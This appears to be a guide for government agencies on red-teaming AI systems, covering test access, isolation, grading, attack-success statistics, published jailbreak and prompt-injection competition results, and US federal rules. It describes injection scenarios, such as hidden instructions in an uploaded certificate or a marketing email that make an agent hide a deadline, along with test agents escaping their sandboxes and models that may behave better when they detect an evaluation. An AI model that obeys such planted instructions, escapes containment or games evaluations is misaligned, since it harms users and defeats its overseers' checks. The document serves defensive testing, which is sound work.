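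| Safeguards removed | A version with filters or trained refusals switched off | What the system could do if its safeguards failed |
| Weights | The model itself | Whether someone with a copy could compute attacks or strip out the safeguards |

The agency only partly controls this choice. The Japan AI Safety Institute points out that customers of a commercial model can usually test it only from the outside. They also don't know what data the developer trained it on, so testers struggle to check whether it leaks personal information from that data. The agency can give testers more access to the parts it controls. The licensing agency's contractor can show them the search component and filters, and switch the filters off in a test copy, even though they still can't see inside the model.

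Testing without inside knowledge matches what an outside attacker knows on the first day, and the institute considers it the closest to an attacker's position. But an attacker may have months to work out what a filter blocks, while testers may have two weeks. Showing testers the filter's settings makes up for some of the missing time. An agency with a small budget should therefore usually share its documents, after first giving testers a day or two to attack without them.

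The main danger is that people will later quote a result without stating what level of access the testers had. For example, a clean result from testing through the public website is no evidence about what a dishonest employee could do.

### Rules of engagement and legal protection

Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries, and good intentions may not protect the tester. Before testing starts, someone with authority over the system must sign a document specifying which systems may be tested, when, by whom and with which techniques. The agency can give permission only for what it controls, so it cannot authorise an attack on its cloud provider. A developer's terms may also limit the number of queries or forbid attempts to defeat the model's safeguards. The agency should get the developer's agreement in writing, because the developer may otherwise suspend the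 account during the test.

The Japan AI Safety Institute advises organisations that use outside testers to sign a contract that covers confidential information and security measures, bans subcontracting and allows audits. The contract can also settle who is liable if the exercise causes damage. When working on commercial services, testers should avoid sending large volumes of queries or doing anything that could affect other customers.

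The rules also need conditions for stopping. If a tester at the licensing agency unexpectedly opens a real applicant's file, she should stop, record only enough to prove what happened and call a named person. If she finds an urgent flaw, she should tell the agency the same day, before the report is ready.

Real attackers may also be active during the exercise. A security officer who sees thousands of strange requests at night needs to find out within minutes whether they come from the testers. If nobody who knows is on call, the officer may shut down a harmless test or, worse, ignore a real intrusion.

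Testers sometimes leave out a scenario for ethical, legal or social reasons. The institute recommends that the report describe any high-risk scenario they skipped, since a reader could otherwise assume that the testers tried it and it failed.

### Isolating the test environment

In July 2026, models in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests escaped their isolation from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Testers therefore have to protect outsiders as well as the agency's own service from the test.

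The most specific US government advice on this is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents working for long periods with little supervision, but they may also suit organisations that put such agents to use. Several of them apply directly to a red team with AI attackers:

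- Give the agent access only to the information, systems and tools that its task requires.
- Where possible, build the test machines for one use.
- Limit network access, ideally to a list of approved addresses, and send necessary traffic through a monitored gateway.
- Tell the agent what its task covers and what it may not do.
- Build a way to block or end its activity quickly.

NIST, NSA and CISA tell designers to expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in a system's setup. They also recommend having both people and AI attack the containment before relying on it. Testers should use AI attackers only where an action outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems.

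The instruction to the agent is the weakest of these measures because it works only if the agent obeys. UK AISI learned this from the incident in its cyber tests, and had to work with the software platform GitHub to remove material the agent had left there. SecurityBrief UK reports that UK AISI is now tightening internet access, adding monitoring that can stop an agent as it acts, and reviewing its test designs so that containment does not depend on a model obeying its limits.

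Stronger isolation takes more work, so testers should match the level of isolation to the risk. AISI publishes tools for light and heavy isolation, and a protocol for choosing between them. The lighter tools use containers, which separate programs that share one operating system. For high-risk tests, AISI provides virtual machines, which each have their own operating system and are harder to escape.

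The licensing agency's test is simpler. Its contractor can copy the assistant, fill the copy with records of invented applicants and redirect all outgoing email to a test mailbox. Any address that an attack extracts will then not belong to a real person.

A copy may behave differently from the live system. The contractor might leave out a filter, or load only 50 tidy case files when the real office has 90,000 messy ones. The Japan AI Safety Institute allows for tests on the live system but warns that they can slow the service, set off alarms and contaminate any system that learns from its users. Staff may have to relax some defences during a test, and someone has to restore them afterwards and close the testers' accounts. The licensing agency could run most attacks on the copy and repeat a few harmless ones on the live system to check that both respond the same way.

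### Attacking by hand, with tools and with AI

The Japan AI Safety Institute describes three rounds of attacks. Testers first try many known attacks on the model, regardless of the system's purpose, to see which kinds work. They then adapt the successful ones to the system they are testing. Finally, they attack the whole system to see whether bad output causes any harm.

Automated tools suit the first round because they send prepared attacks one after another and can repeat them exactly. Free examples include Microsoft's PyRIT, Nvidia's Garak and Project Moonshot from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. UK AISI offers Inspect, a general testing framework that other government institutions also use. Inspect's companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to AISI, but most are benchmarks rather than attacks.

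People do better in the second and third rounds because they can respond to what they see. In the institute's method, they start from the harm and work backwards. At the licensing agency, the harm is a licence for an unqualified electrician, which requires a draft recommending approval. The tester therefore writes an instruction that would produce such a draft and looks for a way to get it into the file. Three barriers stand in the way, and she should record which of them stops her:

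1. Software that reads and filters the upload may remove the instruction.
2. The model may ignore it.
3. A filter on the output, or the caseworker, may catch the draft.

If the model obeys every time and only the caseworker prevents harm, the agency has one working defence and should know it.

AI agents can take over some of this work. Given a goal and a strategy, an agent writes its own attacks and changes them as it goes. The institute wrote in March 2025 that agents sometimes find attack routes experts had not considered, but that someone skilled has to set them up. Agents have since become much better at attacking. At the prices UK AISI has reported, even a small agency could afford many hours of automated attack, although it would still need someone to contain the agents and check their findings.

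The most common shortcut is to stop after the first round. A contractor can run a free scanner overnight and deliver a long list of blocked prompts, but the scanner doesn't test for attacks involving electricians, case files or former partners. Testers also need to record the exact inputs, outputs, settings and model version, because engineers will have to repeat each successful attack to check that their fix works.

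### Grading the outputs

The team should write down what counts as a successful attack before the attacks begin. For the hidden instruction, success could mean that the draft recommends approval for an applicant whose file lacks the required certificate. Without a definition, one grader might count any odd phrase as a success while another counts only a full recommendation.

The Japan AI Safety Institute also wants the team to agree in advance how much proof it needs. The testers could show that an attack is possible in principle, give evidence that it would probably work, or carry it out. For an old software library, a version number that matches a known flaw may be enough, but the agency will probably want the testers to demonstrate a leak of personal data.

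A large test can produce far more text than people can read, so testers often use a program or another model to grade the outputs. The institute warns that automated scans produce many false positives. This matters most when real successes are rare. For example, if 20 of 10,000 attempts succeed, an automated grader might catch 18 of them but also wrongly flag 1% of the 9,980 failures, or about 100. Only about 15% of the 118 flagged outputs would be real successes. A manager who saw only the total would think that attacks succeeded about six times as often as they did.

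People can correct this by reading the 118 flagged outputs. To find the two successes the grader missed, they would also have to read some of the outputs it did not flag, and a random sample of those may well contain neither. The team should therefore add a few known successes to the outputs and check how many the grader flags.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent of each other, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

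1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attack has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. A supplier could still truthfully advertise the system as blocking 98% of attacks.

Testers often have the opposite problem, in which they tried many times and nothing worked. They can't conclude that the true rate is zero, but they can ask how high it could be before their clean run became implausible. By convention, they look for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

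(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

This 95% upper bound is nearly 10% after 30 attempts without a success, about 1% after 300, and 0.1% after about 3,000. For the 508 jailbreak attempts that GOV.UK Chat stopped, it is about 0.6%.

The bound is less reassuring than it seems, because a system with a true failure rate of 0.23% has an even chance of getting through 300 attempts without a failure, and the same chance of failing at least once in the next 300.

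Both formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the result of one attempt does not affect the result of another. The upper bound also assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test. An adaptive attacker, who studies each failure and changes the next attempt, violates all three assumptions.

Attempts may not be independent even without adaptation. Suppose 2% of a very large stock of techniques always work and the rest never do. A tester who tries 100 techniques at random has an 87% chance of finding one that works. If she picks one at random and repeats it 100 times, her chance is 2%, although she would also report "100 attempts". An attacker who finds a working technique can reuse it, which raises his success rate from 2% to 100%.

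Learning has a similarly large effect. At a constant success rate of 0.1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has less than a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. If the attacker instead starts at 0.1% and learns enough from each failure to raise the rate by 0.1 percentage points, the hundredth attempt has a 10% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success across all 100 is over 99%.

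The upper bound from 300 failed attempts applies only to similar attempts, not to a technique that someone invents next month. An attacker can also practise on another agency's assistant, so the first attempt that the licensing agency sees may succeed.

The formulas still help with planning because they show when a test is too small to mean much. For adaptive attackers, the agency also needs to know how hard the testers tried. "No success in 300 attempts" is weak evidence if a scanner sent 300 old prompts. It is much stronger if two experienced testers spent a week on the system, knew how the filters worked and changed their approach after every failure. A good report therefore lists successes and attempts for each technique, along with the testers' time, access and freedom to adapt.

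### Ranking the findings

The licensing agency's testers might come back with four findings:

| Finding | Successes in 200 attempts | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| An email draws out another applicant's home address | 1 | Critical |
| An instruction in a certificate produces a draft recommending approval | 6 | High |
| The assistant reveals the instructions its contractor wrote | 150 | Medium |
| The assistant writes a rude draft when an applicant is rude | 120 | Low |

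Sorting the list by success rate would almost reverse it. The address leak comes first because someone could use the address to hurt a former partner, and that harm could not be undone. The attacker also needs only an email account and can write as often as he likes. A rude draft is embarrassing, but the caseworker will notice it, so it ranks lower.

The contractor's instructions contain no secrets, so revealing them does no direct harm. But the Japan AI Safety Institute warns against dismissing such findings, because attackers can use what they learn to prepare a more harmful attack. For example, if the instructions explain how the assistant selects case files, they may help someone cause the address leak. Testers should look for such combinations before they rank the findings.

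The institute splits this work between two reports. The testers describe each attack, why they count it as a success and what it could do to the system. The system's managers then add the likely effect on the organisation's work and write the final report. The testers need the managers' help because they may not know, for example, that a wrong address can endanger someone. However, the managers want to launch on time, which gives them a reason to rate findings as less serious. An agency can guard against this by keeping the testers' original rating in the final report, with a written reason for any change.

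Testers and managers have no settled scale for rating severity. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set their own severity scores for incidents in which an agent oversteps its limits, and list such scores as an area for future work. One contractor may rate a finding "high" that another would rate "medium", so an agency should ask for the reasoning behind each rating.

### Fixing, retesting and deciding

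The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends making repairs in stages, with emergency measures first, then temporary ones and finally a lasting solution. The licensing agency could switch off the search across all case files the same day. It could add a filter for other people's addresses within a week, and have the contractor rebuild the search over the following month so that it opens only the file of the person who wrote in. The filter might miss an address that the model spells out in words, and only the rebuilt search removes the cause, so the agency should keep the finding open until the new search is in place.

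Engineers then have to show that the repair works, and a short retest can easily mislead them. The hidden instruction succeeded in 6 of 200 attempts, or 3%. If the contractor changed nothing and tried the same attack 20 times, there would be a 54% chance that every attempt failed. The contractor needs about 100 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once if the fault remains.

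Repeating the original attack is also too easy a test, because the contractor may have blocked one sentence without fixing the weakness. The testers should learn how the repair works and try to get around it. They should also run ordinary cases, since a filter that removes every address may delete the agency's own address from its letters. Majumdar and colleagues want organisations to track each finding, fix it in order of risk and check that the fix causes no new problems. They call red teaming without these steps "merely a performative exercise".

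Under the Japanese procedure, the red team disbands once management has approved the improvement plan, and the retest comes in a later step, "if necessary". This is a weakness, because the people who know the attacks best may be working elsewhere by then. An agency that hires outside testers should use the original contract to reserve some of their days for the retest.

After the retest, a named person who has read the open findings should decide whether to launch, launch with limits, wait or abandon the project. If a committee merely "notes" the report, the launch may go ahead by default.

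### From the red-team report to an authorization to operate

Red-team findings, such as the address leak, should change what reviewers look for in the rest of the security review.

| Part of the review | What reviewers ask | What the leak adds |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Which parts can reach which data? | One email can reach every case file through the search |
| Suppliers | Who provides each part, and what must they tell us? | The contractor has to give notice before it changes the search or the model |
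| Logging | What does the system record, and who looks at it? | Nobody at the agency noticed the successful attack |
| Access rights | What may each person and program do? | The assistant can open files that the caseworker did not choose |
| Incident plan | Who acts, and how fast? | Staff need to find out which replies have already gone out |

The Japan AI Safety Institute wants the red-team report to record whether the system's operators detected each successful attack. A successful attack that sets off an alarm within a minute is a much smaller problem than one that leaves no trace.

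For the supplier questions, agencies can consult NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile*, a preliminary draft from December 2025. In a summary of the draft in *Cybersecurity Insight*, Farmer and Abutouq list inventories of models, agents, access keys and datasets, and maps of how data moves through the whole system. The draft also recommends AI-specific contract terms and including important suppliers in incident planning. The licensing agency could do most of this in a few pages, and would quickly find out whether it knows which model its contractor uses.

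The incident plan has to allow for slow diagnosis. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system failed. It recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before launch, covering what to do with the system during those weeks. At the licensing agency, caseworkers could go back to writing their own replies. The agency should practise this for a day, especially if it plans to cut staff once the assistant is in use.

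US federal agencies already choose their security measures from a NIST catalogue, SP 800-53, which calls each measure a control. NIST is preparing overlays for AI, which are selections from the catalogue with advice on applying each control to a particular kind of system. In an outline for predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants, NIST (2026) proposed controls that cover much of the review:

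- penetration testing and threat modelling
- separate test environments
- least privilege, which means giving each user and program only the access it needs
- event logging
- provenance, or records of where components came from

NIST chooses the controls by matching them to the attacks in its taxonomy. A reviewer could then take an attack found by a red team and look up the controls that should have stopped it.

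The overlays are late. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026, and planned to publish final versions of the whole series in 2027 if resources allow. When NIST last updated the project page, on 20 October 2026, its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still consisted of a concept paper and the outline. The update mainly changed the name, because an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

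An agency can use the outline as a checklist but cannot claim to comply with it. The outline assumes that the agency already has a working security programme and NIST's standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems. An agency without these has more urgent work than adopting an AI overlay. The licensing agency's assistant would fall under a separate volume on generative AI, which NIST planned to release after the one on predictive AI.

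In the US federal process, the official who can authorise the system receives a package containing a plan that describes the system and its controls, a report on how well the controls work, and a list of remaining weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The red-team findings belong in both the report and the list. If the team sends them only as a separate attachment, the official may sign without connecting the address leak to the access rights that caused it.

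If the licensing agency were a federal body, the official might authorise the assistant on condition that it searches only the file of the person who wrote in, that a caseworker reads every draft, and that the contractor reports any change of model before making it. She should also decide which changes would require a new test. A new model would require one, as would permission to send replies without a caseworker reading them, but a spelling correction in the assistant's instructions would not.

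## What test results show and what they miss

The official who signs an authorization to operate will probably see only a written report that, for example, the system blocked every jailbreak or the attack success rate was 3%, meaning that 3% of attempts achieved the attacker's goal. Published studies give very different figures for similar systems, largely because their testers differed in skill, time and counting method.

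### GAO's covert test of four AI platforms

In spring 2026, investigators from GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, secretly used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to find out whether they would help someone plan a terrorist attack. All four did, according to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) explains that the investigators tested each platform once, on one of two randomly assigned scenarios. Two platforms got a scenario about a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two got one about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Brinsa's *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026), a consultant's summary of the full report, adds that the investigators planned to stop a test as soon as a platform gave them potentially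 feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. Every platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours.

Each platform's safeguards reacted at some point, by refusing a request, removing information or suspending the account. The investigators started with prepared prompts from NIST, MITRE and academic studies, and Brinsa reports that these failed to get past the safeguards on all four platforms. The investigators succeeded only when they improvised, using techniques that GAO calls common but did not publish. If the investigators had stopped after the prepared prompts, GAO could have reported that every platform passed.

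GAO then checked whether the plans were feasible. Its investigators consulted the commander of a big-city bomb squad and an official at an association of electric companies, looked for the suggested materials and visited suggested sites. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that they found one plan put roads in the wrong place and that high walls at another site would have hidden the target. GAO still judged that a person could probably carry out plans made with the information, though it built no device and could not check every step.

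The testers succeeded on all four platforms. If each effort had a 47% chance of success, all four would succeed only about 5% of the time, so the safeguards probably failed at least half the time against testers like these. One success on one platform is much weaker evidence about that platform. Readers also can't use the results to rank the companies, because GAO concealed which platform produced which plan and gave the platforms different scenarios.

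GAO also had no comparison group working with only a search engine and a library. It says the information was not new, and that the platforms assembled in hours what might otherwise take weeks or months. This is plausible, but the four tests did not measure how much time the platforms saved.

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the test. Google noted that GAO had used earlier models. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test, per GAO* (2026), Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system but said it could not verify the findings and disputed the comparison between models. GAO's results predate the claimed improvements, so checking those claims would require repeating the test.

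Brinsa writes that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and, by its own count, found three that fell short of its current policy. About 99% of the responses therefore passed, yet the investigators still got what they wanted. This can happen because an attacker needs only a few useful answers and can ignore the refusals. An agency that is offered a refusal rate should ask how often a tester with a harmful goal eventually achieved that goal.

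### Public competitions to attack agents

Competitions produce far more data than GAO's four tests did. In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran one sponsored by UK AISI and by developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts in a month, competing for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked agents built on 22 frontier models in 44 simulated settings. In one setting, the attacker had to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records. Software judged the attempts, and experts from the government institutes could settle appeals.

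More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Depending on the method of counting, the same competition yields three very different results:

| Method of counting | Result |
|---|---|
| Successes as a share of all attempts | About 3.4% |
| Average success rate per user session | 12.7% |
| Share of the target behaviours that attackers eventually produced | 100%, for every model |

A supplier would naturally quote the first figure, and a critic would quote the third. The first is more useful for judging the risk from an attacker who gets one try, such as an applicant whose upload a caseworker will inspect closely if it looks odd. The third is more useful when the attacker can send emails all year.

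The researchers also counted direct attacks and indirect prompt injections separately:

| What the attacker wanted | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All categories | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Participants chose their own targets, so the gap may partly reflect which scenarios attracted the best attackers. It is still wide enough to concern an office that feeds letters from the public to an agent, especially if the office has tested only hostile questions typed into a chat window.

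The attacks also worked on models they were not designed for. The researchers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that were not in the competition. The attacks produced 20% to 60% of the target behaviours with one query per behaviour, and nearly all of them on most models with ten. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Because every attack in the set had already worked at least once, these figures overstate what a beginner would achieve alone, but a beginner may be able to find working attacks online.

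A later competition produced much lower figures. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The second competition was harder to win, so the drop from 27.1% in 2025 to these numbers doesn't show that agents have become several times safer, though some of the improvement may be real. In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and hide it from the user. In one, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent messages. Hidden instructions in a marketing email make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline.

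The method of counting also changed. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts, including the many that participants never submitted for judging. This gives an overall success rate of 3%, compared with 13% if only submissions are counted.

Other conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A stranger writing to a government office would have to guess both. But participants had only one turn, while a real correspondent can write again after reading the reply. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice. They also found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas.

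These rounds now happen regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026, with CAISSI among the partners. It also describes a three-week bug bounty for indirect prompt injection against agent software that companies sell. Results from that bounty should be more informative for buyers than results from tests with simulated tools.

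### When attackers adapt to the defence

In January 2025, CAISI published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which measured the effect of better attacks on the same agent. The experiment used AgentDojo, a public test in which an agent handles simulated email, travel bookings, chat messages and bank payments while some of the material it reads contains hostile instructions. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. Red teamers from the American and British institutes then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best of them worked 81% of the time.

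CAISI also found that repeating attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. It recommended looking at results task by task, because an average can combine frequent trivial failures with rare serious ones. The 81% figure is now mainly of historical interest, since the model is old and the 2026 competition found much lower rates for newer ones. The jump from 11% to 81% still matters to any agency whose contractor proposes to run only a standard set of attacks.

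Tests of published defences can also overstate how well they work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of their inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attackers studied each defence first, then repeatedly adjusted their attacks using automated search and human testers. Against most of the defences, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

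As part of the study, the researchers held a competition with ten models and five defences. They paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, and anyone who found a shorter one could take the prize from its holder. This gave competitors a reason to keep improving attacks that already worked, an incentive that few paid testers have once they can report a finding.

The study tested defences one at a time, whereas a well-built assistant has several, and a filter that a determined expert can defeat may still stop most casual attackers. The results are therefore a poor reason to remove filters, but they do justify distrusting a filter's advertised success rate unless the testers knew how the filter worked and could change their attacks after each failure. Dziemian and colleagues similarly argue that benchmarks with fixed sets of attacks go out of date quickly, so they want to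 hold new competitions with new scenarios and current models.

### Microsoft's experience with 100 products

Most of these studies used simulated settings, but Microsoft's AI red team has spent years attacking the company's own products. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel et al., January 2025) describes more than 80 of the team's operations.

One of their lessons is that attackers rarely need advanced mathematics. Researchers can compute inputs that defeat a model if they have its weights, but simple methods often work as well, and real attackers prefer them. Another is that old flaws remain dangerous in new products. In one AI application, the team found an outdated video-processing component that could let an attacker make the server send requests to internal systems. A test that only sent hostile prompts to the model would have missed it.

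The team also examined how a chatbot responds to a user in distress, where there is no attacker and no obvious definition of success. Somebody has to judge whether the reply would make the user's situation worse, and an automated grader may not be able to make that judgment.

The paper is a practitioner's account of Microsoft's tests of its own products. Microsoft chose which cases to describe and did not publish success rates that an agency could apply elsewhere. GAO's test later supported the first lesson, since common techniques were enough to defeat the safeguards of four leading companies. The lessons about people and automation need more revision, although people still have to decide what counts as harm. Microsoft treated automation mainly as a way to help human testers test more, but by December 2026 OpenAI's models could take over UK AISI's hardest simulated network without human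 help.

### Why a clean result can mislead

Testing cannot prove that a system is safe. Even if hundreds of attacks fail, the true success rate could still be high enough for an attacker to succeed through repeated attempts.

Agencies can get stronger assurance from the system's design, because testers can check an access restriction, such as limiting searches to one applicant's file, much more thoroughly than a model's response to every possible sentence.

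The testers' skill and the time they have also affect the result. In the 2026 competition, a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the figures. A contractor who sends two inexperienced people for a week may find fewer problems than a better contractor would, and the agency could easily mistake this for a sign that the system is secure.

Testers need more than computing skills. In their review of the field, Majumdar and colleagues cite research showing that most testing is still in English, that most AI experts overlook the risk from insiders, and that many company testers know little about the languages, cultures and laws involved. A housing office whose tenants write in Polish and Urdu needs testers who can write hostile letters in those languages and recognise bad advice in the replies.

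Test results also go out of date. GAO tested the platforms in spring and released its report on 18 November, by which time every company said its product had changed. An old result can still be useful because weaknesses can survive an update, but nobody should assume that they did or did not. The licensing agency can keep its successful attacks and rerun them whenever its contractor changes the model. This takes little work and will show whether an old flaw has returned, but it won't reveal flaws that the new model has introduced.

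The newest difficulty is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), UK AISI reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its results will overstate how well it behaves in actual use.

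The 96% figure means that testers can no longer assume a model treats a test like ordinary work, though it does not by itself show that the model behaved better. The problem is most serious for tests of whether an agent will break rules on its own initiative, because a model that detects signs of a test can follow the rules until the test is over. It matters less for checks of whether a password or an access restriction works, since these do not depend on the model's behaviour.

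An agency can reduce the problem by making tests realistic. Case files from "Test Applicant 1" to "Test Applicant 50" are an obvious clue, but plausible names, spelling mistakes and missing pages make invented applicants harder to recognise. Testers can also run the same scenario with more and fewer signs of a test and compare the results. After launch, staff should compare the assistant's logged behaviour with what the testers saw, because the logs record real work instead of a simulation.

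### Reassurance or repair?

Some critics argue that red teaming often serves to reassure the public, and that organisations define it too narrowly to address the important questions. Majumdar and colleagues note that the field has not agreed on what a red-team exercise should cover, how to structure it or how to assess its results. A company can therefore choose an easy exercise, publish the outcome and take credit for having been tested.

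Majumdar and colleagues also criticize AI red teams for collecting clever ways to make a finished model misbehave instead of challenging the assumptions behind it. They want red teams to ask whether the system works in people's interests and whether it could work against them, and to include policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the relevant field alongside engineers. For New York's business chatbot, an employment lawyer asking plain questions would probably have been more useful than a jailbreak expert.

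The criticism is fair when nobody has the duty or the money to fix what testers find. It is a weaker argument against red teaming itself, because government tests have led to changes that developers had not made on their own.

The best-documented examples date from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with CAISI and UK AISI. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that the American testers found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's agent. OpenAI's engineers first thought other security measures made the flaws useless to an attacker. But the testers combined them with a known method of hijacking agents and took over another user's agent about half the time. An attacker could then have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws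 within one business day of receiving the testers' report.

This case also partly addresses the complaint about narrowness. The attack combined ordinary software flaws with a weakness in the AI, so testers who looked at only one would have missed it. The company's own engineers had seen the flaws and drawn the wrong conclusion, which is a good reason to let outsiders test.

From May to August 2025, UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, models with the guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models. CyberScoop describes the work as testing and improving the safeguards.

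The largest documented change was at Anthropic. Government testers found several prompt injections that got past Claude's protections. They also found a universal jailbreak (one method that works for many harmful requests) that standard detection tools missed. Anthropic considered the jailbreak so serious that it restructured its whole safeguard system instead of patching the flaw. It also concluded that testers find more sophisticated weaknesses when they have deeper access.

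These accounts come mainly from the companies, which have an interest in describing problems they solved. They leave out how many findings remain open and whether the new safeguards withstood retesting by the same people. GAO's 2026 test shows that later safeguards could still fail. Even so, the changes are specific and costly enough to count against the claim that red teaming is only for show.

Because GAO tested covertly, companies could not prepare and its investigators saw what an ordinary customer would see, but they could not look inside the safeguards that failed to find out why. The institutes' cooperative testing let them do this, and their findings reached engineers who could act on them.

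When Anthropic or OpenAI fixes a safeguard, every agency using the updated service benefits, including those that have never tested anything. But each agency still has to find the flaws in its own setup.

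## What laws, policies and contracts require

An agency may have to look for flaws in its own setup, depending on where it is, what it uses the system for and what its contract contains. Rules for agencies cover how a system is used, such as whether a benefits office may let a model sort claims and what it must check first. Rules for developers cover the model itself, regardless of who uses it, and mostly concern large-scale disasters. An agency can therefore follow its own rules and still buy a model that was barely tested, or badly deploy a model whose developer met all its legal duties.

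Most of the rules for civilian US agencies come from memos that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sends to agency heads. The memos bind agencies directly but apply to companies only through their contracts with agencies.

### The 2024 demand for red-team results

The most explicit federal demand for red-team results came in OMB's *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (September 2024). The requirement covered generative AI bought for general use in more than one part of an agency, such as a chatbot for all staff. Contracts for these products had to require the vendor to provide records of its testing before and after release, its red-team results (including any from third parties) and the steps it took to fix problems. The records had to be detailed enough for the agency to understand the reasoning and, where practicable, reproduce the results.

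OMB also encouraged agencies to ask for results in nine categories of risk, including weapons information, false content, privacy and information security. To help meet the requirement, agencies could use documents from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre (then called the US AI Safety Institute), but they had to ask vendors for more where appropriate.

The rule did not require the vendor to hire outside testers or the agency to run its own attacks. It also excluded generative AI bought for one narrow purpose. If the licensing agency had been a federal body, its assistant would therefore have been exempt, although, unlike many staff chatbots, it reads documents from strangers.

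HackerOne, which sells red teaming, had urged OMB to include red teaming in its guidance on federal AI procurement. In *New Guidance for Federal AI Procurement Embraces Red Teaming*, Woolslayer welcomed its inclusion on the company's behalf and hoped that private buyers would copy the government.

The requirement applied to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 23 March 2025, 180 days after the memo, and to renewals from about the same date. OMB withdrew the memo 11 days later, on 3 April, so there is almost no experience to show whether vendors would have supplied useful records or whether agencies would have read them.

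### Testing high-impact AI

OMB issued two replacement memos that day. The one on using AI is M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Its strictest rules apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, access to public services, or health and safety. A system can be high-impact even if a person reviews its output.

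Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, let people appeal. If the agency cannot see the code or the model, it can test the system by querying it and observing the answers, or by sending evaluation data to the vendor and getting results back.

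The tests have to reflect "expected real-world outcomes", but OMB does not specify any attacks, number of attempts or acceptable failure rate. An agency could meet the testing requirement using only ordinary questions from cooperative users. Such tests would probably catch the false advice listed in the licensing agency's threat table and might catch the biased treatment, but they would miss the instruction hidden in a certificate unless someone at the agency thought to try it.

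M-25-21 requires an independent review of the impact assessment by someone in the same agency who did not take part in developing the system. The official who accepts the risk receives the reviewer's comments and signs the assessment, which usefully makes a named person responsible for the decision. But the reviewer only reads about the system, and so will find different problems from a tester who attacks it.

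Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they follow these practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

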